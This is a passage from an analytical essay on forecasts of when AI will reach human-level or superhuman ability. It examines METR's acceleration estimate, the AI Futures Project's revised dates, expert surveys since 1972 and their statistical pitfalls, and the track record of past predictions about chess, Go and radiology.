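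METR has several doubts about its own estimate. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in AI generally. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster. But the estimate could be too low for future years if models automate more kinds of research.

Outsiders can't settle these doubts from the version Anthropic allowed METR to publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have shown others how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked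 out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a financial reason to welcome a report of rapid progress.

Still, METR's researchers saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, and it would be odd to dismiss their finding just because readers can't see that evidence. Judging by the report, AI is probably already speeding up AI research at one leading company. The report is much weaker evidence that the process will sustain itself. In the simple model above, the first doubling takes twelve months whether or not an explosion follows, so one year of faster progress can't show whether an explosion is coming. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about particular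 obstacles several times during the study and says it isn't confident.

### The moving dates of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published more detailed short-timeline forecasts than anyone else. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others released *AI 2027*, a story in which AI begins to accelerate its own development in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028. At the time, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year, but his median was 2028.

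The group's later forecasts use three milestones:

- An **Automated Coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** exists when such a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

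| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median late 2029 |
| December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034, from the group's model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo gives 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters think it likely in 2027 |
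| November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

In the winter of 2025–26 newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its date for the end of the world. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes Kokotajlo saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the story and gives his new date as around 2030. The group then published a correction explaining that it had never been confident of 2027, and Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises it. By April the group was moving its dates earlier again, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

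METR's study then caused the largest change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from it that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. This fits METR's figures, since 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, which gives 1.7 when added to 1. They stress that speeding up all progress by a factor of 1.7 is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under Sanders's formula, that speedup would take nearly three times the labour.

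They then forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods. Extending the recent improvement in models' "research taste" (roughly, their skill at choosing what to try next) gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-ups that staff report gives mid-2028. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of its research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, a trend that points to late 2027. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026.

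Most of these results rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so they do not independently confirm one another. If those inputs are too high, nearly all the dates are too early. METR's range for the overall acceleration is wide enough on its own to allow very different dates. The model behind the February result gives a noticeably later date when the forecasters also assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May.

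The model had also just failed an important test. In August, the chance that the speed-up would reach 1.7 by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive. Either something very unlikely happened or the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues assume it was wrong. They list possible reasons but could not decide between them. To their credit, they publish their errors and change their minds. But a forecast that moves by a year or more in under three months cannot be accurate to within a year, so there is no reason to rely on the exact month it gives.

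Even with these revisions, every date in the table is 2034 or earlier, so the revisions are small compared with the gap between this view and Hanson's two to four centuries. However, the forecasters all assume that models which are good at coding will soon be good at deciding which research is worth doing. If that assumption is wrong, all their forecasts could be wrong by much more than the revisions suggest. None of their milestones requires a robot that can rewire a house, so even the shortest of these forecasts provides little direct evidence about full automation of labour.

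### Two revisions in November

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw a 15% chance that by 2030 AI would be capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of the sun's energy, and a 40% chance by 2040.

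He was far more worried when he returned to Patel's podcast in November 2026. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within a year companies will produce AI much better than people at almost everything. Patel summarises this as a one in three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. The two milestones differ, but Christiano now considers something he used to think unlikely before 2030 quite possible by the end of 2027.

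He gave his reasons that month in three public lectures, reproduced in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He expects AI to automate AI research as it has begun to automate mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he claimed AI produced more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if it did the same in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and that its experiments need more computing power, but companies are also investing far more in it than in mathematics.

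Machine learning resembles mathematics in that a researcher can often score an idea automatically, by training a model and testing it. But a large training run may take months and cost a great deal of money, while a proof checker can check a proof quickly and at little expense. A higher score also doesn't always mean a better model.

Patel has changed his mind less. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person does in any white-collar work. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the podcast he also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Revenue is a useful check on benchmark scores because customers pay only for what helps them. But it lags behind progress, since a company can't sell a model it hasn't released, and METR's result depends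 on unreleased models.

Many others have moved in the same direction. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, whose median forecast in 2020 was 2052, told readers that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but also that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small community, most of whom still think in terms of a few years. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median of 2050 as recently as May. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most of the recent forecasts had been too slow.

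Christiano's estimate of one in three leaves a two in three chance that nothing of the kind happens within a year, so an uneventful 2027 would not prove him wrong. If he gave the same odds every year, the chance of three uneventful years in a row would still be about 30%, and of five about 13%.

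## What surveys of experts have said since 1972

Surveys can show roughly how common a view is among the people who build AI, which a few well-known forecasters can't. AI Impacts has run the largest series, asking almost the same questions four times of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main dates.

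The table also includes polls by the British AI pioneer Donald Michie, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and by Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI. The 2006 answers come from a vote at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College fifty years after the workshop that launched the field. A year in the last column is the group's 50% date.

| Asked | Who answered | Event | Result |
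| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists (Michie) | Machines reach adult human intelligence | 42% said more than 50 years |
| 2006 | People attending AI@50 | Machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% said more than 50 years, 41% never |
| 2012–13 | 170 experts (Müller and Bostrom, published 2014) | Machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
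| 2016 | 80 fellows of the main American AI society, the AAAI (Etzioni) | Superintelligence | 67.5% said more than 25 years, 25% never |
| 2016 | 352 researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI; FAOL | 2061; 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI; FAOL | 2060; 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI; FAOL | 2047; 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts) | HLMI; FAOL | 2042; 2098 |
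| April–May 2026 | Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, 2047 |

### What "never" and "more than 25 years" meant

More than four fifths of the voters at AI@50 chose "more than 50 years" or "never", the most sceptical result in the table. But the question was whether machines would simulate *every aspect* of human intelligence. Someone who expected machines to do every job could still answer "never" if she counted consciousness or emotion as part of intelligence. Many people at the conference did not work in AI. Six years later, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines doing human professions, and only about 4% of respondents said the chance of this would never reach 50%.

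Etzioni's poll is also hard to interpret because the longest timeframe it offered, short of "never", was "more than 25 years". A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Etzioni added the fellows who chose this option to those who said "never" and reported that 92.5% considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

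Most of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would have chosen that answer too. Their median date for human-level machines was 2040, and they gave a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within another thirty years. The same person could have given the typical answer to both polls, though people have quoted them as evidence for opposing views.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts' HLMI date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. The FAOL date has been less steady. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI date moved one year earlier. Since 2022, the FAOL date has moved 66 years earlier. It was 77 years after the HLMI date in the 2016 survey, 104 years after it in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the latest survey.

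AI Impacts assigns people to one question or the other at random, so such gaps must come from the questions, or whatever comes just before them, rather than from differences between respondents. The most natural explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

Other answers in the 2023 survey count against this. Just before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name one of the last jobs machines would take over. The most common category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and the arts and media (39). Building and repair trades were not in the top five. Respondents also expected machines to be able to wire a new house five years before they could prove publishable theorems.

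Many of the people who gave very late dates for full automation of labor were thinking of mathematicians and programmers rather than electricians. The order of the questions may have encouraged this, since respondents had already considered four jobs, including "AI researcher". But if they thought mathematics and programming would take longest to automate, recent progress in both fields weakens the reasoning behind their dates. In that case, the survey is poor evidence that full automation will take until 2098 or longer, though it may still take that long because of physical work.

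A smaller change in wording also moves the HLMI date by many years. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents to name the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's forecasts reached 50% after 17 years, and the second group's after 34. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

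Forecasts for AI as a whole can also change much more than forecasts for specific tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved one year earlier on average. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' general impression of the field more than their estimates for specific tasks.

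Later writers sometimes mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites AI Impacts' HLMI date but defines HLMI by Müller and Bostrom's much easier standard, which is that machines can do most professions as well as a typical human.

### From individual answers to one date

AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, then averages the curves to get its dates. Averaging the years directly would be simpler but very misleading, because a few people give enormous numbers. The mean answer for when full automation of labor (FAOL) would be 50% likely was about 784,000 years from the time of the survey, while the median was 70 years.

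Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried other ways of combining the same answers, starting with the curves for individual respondents. The gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the curve fitted to their answers put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that passes through all three points, and found that it made little difference across the whole survey.

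It matters more how one combines the curves. Suppose five people give these chances that machines will be able to do every job:

| | Five people's answers | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050 | 1%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 90% | 32% | 5% |
| By 2150 | 10%, 90%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 79% | 95% |

AI Impacts uses the mean, which is higher than the median in the early years because a few people expect quick success, and lower in the later years because a few expect it to take much longer. The median is the middle person's answer and rises more steeply. Adamczewski found this pattern throughout the survey. He prefers the median but says he has very little confidence that it is the better choice.

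He also treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers. Here are his results beside those from the original method, under which he gets 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116:

| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

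Most people have heard only the 2047 figure, because writers quote the HLMI result far more often than the FAOL one. Pooling the two results from the same survey gives a date 26 years later. In the 80% column, pooling alone would give a date between 2110 and 2843, but taking the median gives 2103, which is earlier than both, because the median is not affected by how long the most sceptical respondents think it will take.

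The year 2843, which someone might cite as evidence of a very long wait, comes from a minority whose curves stay low for centuries and are included in the mean. The mean also hides how sceptical some of them are. If one person gives a 1% chance and another gives 10%, the average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average is still about 5%.

Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show more clearly how many researchers expect to wait a century or more. Among people who named years, half thought HLMI would be 50% likely within 20 years, and only about 15% chose 50 years or more. For FAOL, the median answer was 70 years, and about 15% chose 200 years or more. Waits as long as those Robin Hanson calculated are therefore fairly common in answers about occupations but rare in answers about tasks.

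According to their fitted curves, one large group of experts considers FAOL nearly certain to have arrived by 2100, while another gives it almost no chance. The published date of 2116 falls between the two groups and describes neither well. Adamczewski recommends reporting at least two points on the curve along with the range of opinion. In his pooled analysis, the middle half of experts gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048.

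### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 authors to take its survey, and 15% took part. It sent 19,874 invitations for its December 2024 survey, and the response rate fell to 10%. These rates are normal for surveys of this size, and a recent survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of only 4%. But if the people who reply hold unusual views, a large sample doesn't make the results representative.

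AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group tries to prevent this. The group writes to every author it can find at six leading conferences and journals, pays respondents, and describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. In 2023, 95% of those who answered a question finished the survey. AI Impacts also looked up who had not replied. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and those who did respond expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents.

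If half of the researchers invited had studied in Asia, that group would make up 42% of respondents. We roughly estimate that raising their share to 50% would bring the HLMI date forward by about one year.

Some researchers refuse to take part because they dislike the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined after reading the 2023 questions because many of them took the perspective of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. A very small informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents, or 8.5% of everyone invited, stay away because of their opinions. Even if all of them gave HLMI no chance by 2047, including them would lower the overall estimate for that year only from 50% to about 46%, assuming the other non-respondents think like the people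 who replied.

AI Impacts' best-known check for bias is less relevant to its forecast dates. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. This suggests that worried researchers are not inflating the risk figure, but they could still expect HLMI much sooner than their colleagues do.

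Selection also happens before the invitations go out, because people who expect AI to go far are more likely to make a career of it. That would make the forecast dates too early. But Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on. Many of the researchers with the shortest timelines work at those companies, so having too few of them probably makes the dates later. Nobody has measured either effect.

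Müller and Bostrom's four groups give some idea of how much forecasts may depend on who is surveyed. People at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median forecast of 2040, while those among the 100 most-cited AI researchers who replied gave a median of 2050. This ten-year difference is large, but much smaller than the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL).

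The answers in the latest AI Impacts survey were also already old when it was published. Respondents gave them before any of the 2025 and 2026 models came out, so the forecast of 2042 is little evidence of what the same people would say now.

### The panel that predicts its own opinion

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids some of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly, in a group it calls the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) counts computer scientists, economists and technologists as experts, so many panelists do not build AI systems. In spring 2026 the panel forecast AGI under the Institute's definition, which requires AI to beat top professionals at nearly all desk work.

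The Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, rather than when it would exist. No single test could compare AI with professionals in every office job, so the Institute uses the panel's future opinion to judge whether a forecast came true.

This makes the question possible to settle, but panellists then have to predict one another's judgments as well as progress in AI. An economist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects her colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The published medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters may be somewhat later than the dates when panellists think AGI will arrive. They could also be earlier than those dates if panellists expect their colleagues to say too soon that AGI has arrived, as some researchers already have.

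Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Institute first presented one result in the panel's 2025 report as though experts gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. The question actually asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled that scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Every panellist could have given that answer without any of them predicting that most would choose the scenario. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute corrected the wording after criticism in which the blogger titotal played an important part. The 2026 question about AGI asks for the chance of a majority, so its 80% is a probability.

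The panel's median forecast is 2050, but its members think AI could change society greatly before then. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would be at least as great as agriculture's, although their AGI forecasts imply about a 20% chance that the panel will have recognised AGI by 2039. Some of them evidently think AI could transform society without meeting the Institute's definition of AGI.

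### Metaculus and a poll from October 2026

Metaculus is a forecasting website where anyone can enter a prediction and revise it at any time. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires one system to do four things:

- hold a two-hour conversation, including images and sound, without expert judges being able to tell it from a person
- assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot body
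- answer exam questions across a wide range of subjects with 90% average accuracy
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, also with 90% accuracy

The combined forecast moved from about 2031 at the start of 2025 to about 2033 at the end. In late July 2026 it stood at October 2032, with about 1,900 people taking part. Metaculus also has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, which replaces the model car with an old video game and sets simpler tests of language and mathematics. The forecast for the easier question stood at August 2028.

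Both readings predate the study of Anthropic that METR published in November. Models can already pass the exam and programming tests in the harder question, so its date depends mainly on the conversation and car tests. An AI could pass all four and still be unable to replace an accountant, let alone an electrician, which is one reason the Metaculus date is so much earlier than the panel's. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to forecast it.

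In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. It used an even looser definition of AGI, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of those who replied said AGI already exists, another 44% expected it within five years, and only 4% said it was impossible.

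With so few respondents, these percentages could easily be wrong by ten points. Although 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, 52% said it would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have given both answers. Like McCarthy, these people think an essential idea is missing, or was until recently, but they don't conclude that the wait will be long. In a 2025 AAAI survey, most respondents similarly doubted that scaling up present methods would be enough.

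## How past predictions have turned out

People who distrust every forecast of human-level AI often say it has been twenty years away since the 1950s. If so, a forecast of 2046 deserves no more trust today than a forecast of 1980 did in 1960. Testing this claim requires old forecasts, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities.

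### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year, for example by taking the middle of a range. They classed 62 predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Twenty-one of the expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39%) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. The 15 predictions that had already failed had put AI a similar number of years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from amateur ones, or new predictions from failed old ones.

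Experts were expected to do badly. Psychologists find that experts judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 1990 that AI would arrive in 2015 had to wait twenty-five years, too late for the result to help them much.

Four years later, Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for expertise. They had a column for how each predictor had arrived at a date, and exactly 62 entries carried the label "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore land among the non-experts, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could land among the experts. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and Hans Moravec each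 appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong sorted an edited version of the data again, this time by the predictor's field:

| Group | AI is 10–25 years away | AI is more than 75 years away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

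The groups are tiny (54% of the AGI researchers is probably seven people out of thirteen), but their predictions differ. So the finding that experts make similar predictions to everyone else does not hold. Predictions still cluster at around twenty years away, though much less strongly among AI researchers who don't specialise in AGI. Most of the predicted dates are still in the future, so these results don't show which group is more accurate.

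The similarity between the failed predictions and the rest is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with fairly short timelines could have failed by 2012. A forecast made in 1990 for 2050, however bad, could not have been among the fifteen failed predictions.

In the saying that human-level AI is always twenty years away, "always" is harder to support than "twenty years". AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a set of 65 predictions, from which the group had removed duplicates, survey results and entries that weren't about general AI. Predictors gave similar waits before and after 2000, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are little evidence of a pattern lasting seventy years. All six predictions from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6%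 of the time, so the earliest forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones.

According to Muehlhauser, about 70% of the individual forecasts come from three sources: the first AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s, and interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Between those periods, few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see within the next few decades. AI Impacts' surveys show that the expected wait has shortened more recently. Enthusiasts tend to say in public that human-level AI is twenty years away, but the field has not consistently believed this.

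### Predicting AI before one's own death

Critics also often say that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would upload their minds into computers, and noticed that the predicted dates fell around each man's seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after her and the writer Joel Garreau.

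Under the Maes-Garreau law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, so older people should predict shorter waits. If everyone expected to live to 80, for example, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20. But AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between a predictor's age and the predicted wait, which is practically zero. Armstrong and Sotala compared 55 predictions with the predictors' life expectancy, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death.

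Some individual cases fit the law. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016. But such cases can be found whatever the general pattern is, and Maes had only a short list of colleagues with an unusual interest in uploading. Wishful thinking may still influence some forecasters, but the forecasts don't show the pattern the law describes.

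### Who speaks in public

Someone who expects AI in fifteen years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects little this century, so public predictions may skew early. AI Impacts tested this by comparing public statements with surveys of similar people. The median date from AI researchers was 2051 in public predictions and 2062 in Kruel's interviews. For AGI researchers, it was 2033 in public predictions, 2040 in a 2009 conference survey and 2031 in Kruel's interviews. Survey dates were later in about half of the seven comparisons, and the rest showed no clear difference. AI Impacts puts the gap at roughly a decade, but the groups were not closely matched, and Kruel's interviews are in both sets of data.

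The oldest survey is a better guide to experts' overall record than the famous quotations from Simon and Minsky. In 1972, Donald Michie asked computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence, and 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, but the third and largest group was right. Simon's and Minsky's predictions therefore don't show that AI experts always promise too much, although "more than 50 years" was the easiest answer to get right.

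### What seventy years of failure imply

Attempts to build AGI have so far failed. In his *Report on Semi-informative Priors* (2021) for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson, who later extended Ajeya Cotra's model, worked out what a forecaster could infer from that fact alone. A prior is an estimate made before looking at the detailed evidence. Davidson based his on little more than the date when people began trying to build AGI and a guess at how hard such projects usually are.

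Suppose the chance of success in the first year of trying is 1/N. Each failed year is a little evidence that the task is harder than it looked, so after m failed years the chance for the next year falls to 1/(N + m). The chance of success at some point in the next n years is then

n / (N − 1 + m + n).

AI became a field of research in 1956, so in 2026 m is 70. For the years up to 2100, n is 74.

| N | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2100 | Year when the chance reaches 50% |
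| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 12% | 51% | 2097 |
| 100 | 6% | 30% | 2195 |
| 300 | 3% | 17% | 2395 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 6% | 3095 |

All four rows use the same seventy years of failure, but their 50% dates differ by a thousand years because failure lowers a forecast sharply only if the forecaster expected early success. With N = 2, the founders of AI would have had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Seventy years of failure cut the chance for the next year to about 1.4%. With N = 300, the chance of success within 74 years was only 20% in 1956, and seventy years of failure lower the chance for the next 74 years to 17%. A forecaster who starts with N = 300 has learned almost nothing from the record, and the long wait comes almost entirely from the choice of N.

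The history of AI doesn't determine N, so Davidson looked at how often people had succeeded at comparable goals, such as building ambitious technologies that a serious field was pursuing and resolving famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured values between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. He rejected N = 2, which is Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from its record, because a 50% chance of success in the first year seemed absurdly high.

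He also questioned whether years are the right unit to count. Far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. If effort doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much of it as all the years before, so past failures are weaker evidence against success soon. Partly for this reason, his central estimates were higher than those in the N = 300 row: 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100.

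The calculation deliberately leaves out the most important evidence, which is how much machines have improved. It would give the same 17% if the best program of 2026 could barely play draughts, because it counts every year without AGI as a failure, whatever progress was made. To include progress, a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely the progress seen so far would be if AGI were coming this century than if it were not. If it were ten times as likely, a figure chosen purely for illustration, the 17% would become 67%, the 51% would become 91%, and the 6% for N = 1,000 would become about 41%.

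The figure of ten may be much too high or too low, but past failures alone don't justify expecting a long wait. People who expect one will say that impressive programs have appeared in every decade, but they also need a reason to think that recent progress is weak evidence against it.

### Chess, Go and radiology

Many predictions about particular tasks can now be checked. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence, and that such a program might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Like Hubert Dreyfus, Hofstadter had overestimated what chess requires.

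Hofstadter's mistake shows that a distinguished student of the mind could be wrong about what machines needed. It also means that the victory was a much smaller step towards general intelligence than he would have thought in 1979. He stayed sceptical for a quarter of a century after the victory, until language models changed his mind. In a 2023 interview he said that he had thought of machines rivalling people as a very distant goal, and that some of his core beliefs were now collapsing. He expected machines to eclipse people soon, and the thought frightened him.

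The clearest errors were about Go. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's forecast and less than two after Coulom's. Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, and his guess would have been reasonable if progress had continued at the old rate, but he did not foresee how much neural networks would speed it up.

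The best-known recent forecast to overestimate progress also dates from 2016. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. The *New York Times* reported that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016. Hinton conceded to the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

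Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss the results with other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for mistakes. Hinton mistook the most visible task in the job for the whole job. Hut and Coulom were forecasting a single task with a clear score, and machines succeeded at it sooner than they predicted. The sample is small, but it matches the difference between HLMI and FAOL forecasts. It is a reason not to assume that early success at a task means the whole occupation will be automated early.

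### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts are more useful because they are now stated as probabilities or numbers and later checked. Most of the outcomes below come from Todd, who scored eighteen months of forecasts in October 2026. The Olympiad forecast comes from a 2022 tournament that Williams describes. FrontierMath is a collection of extremely hard math problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming.

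| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters) | AI achieved it in July 2025 |
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
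| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

All six forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, and Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench were higher than most other people's. The six misses are weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because nearly all of them have the same cause, a speed-up in AI progress.

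Todd's explanation of his errors probably applies to other forecasters too. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A score that has climbed from 2% to 4% is more likely to double again than to gain another two points, so a test on which models score close to zero can be nearly solved a year or two later.

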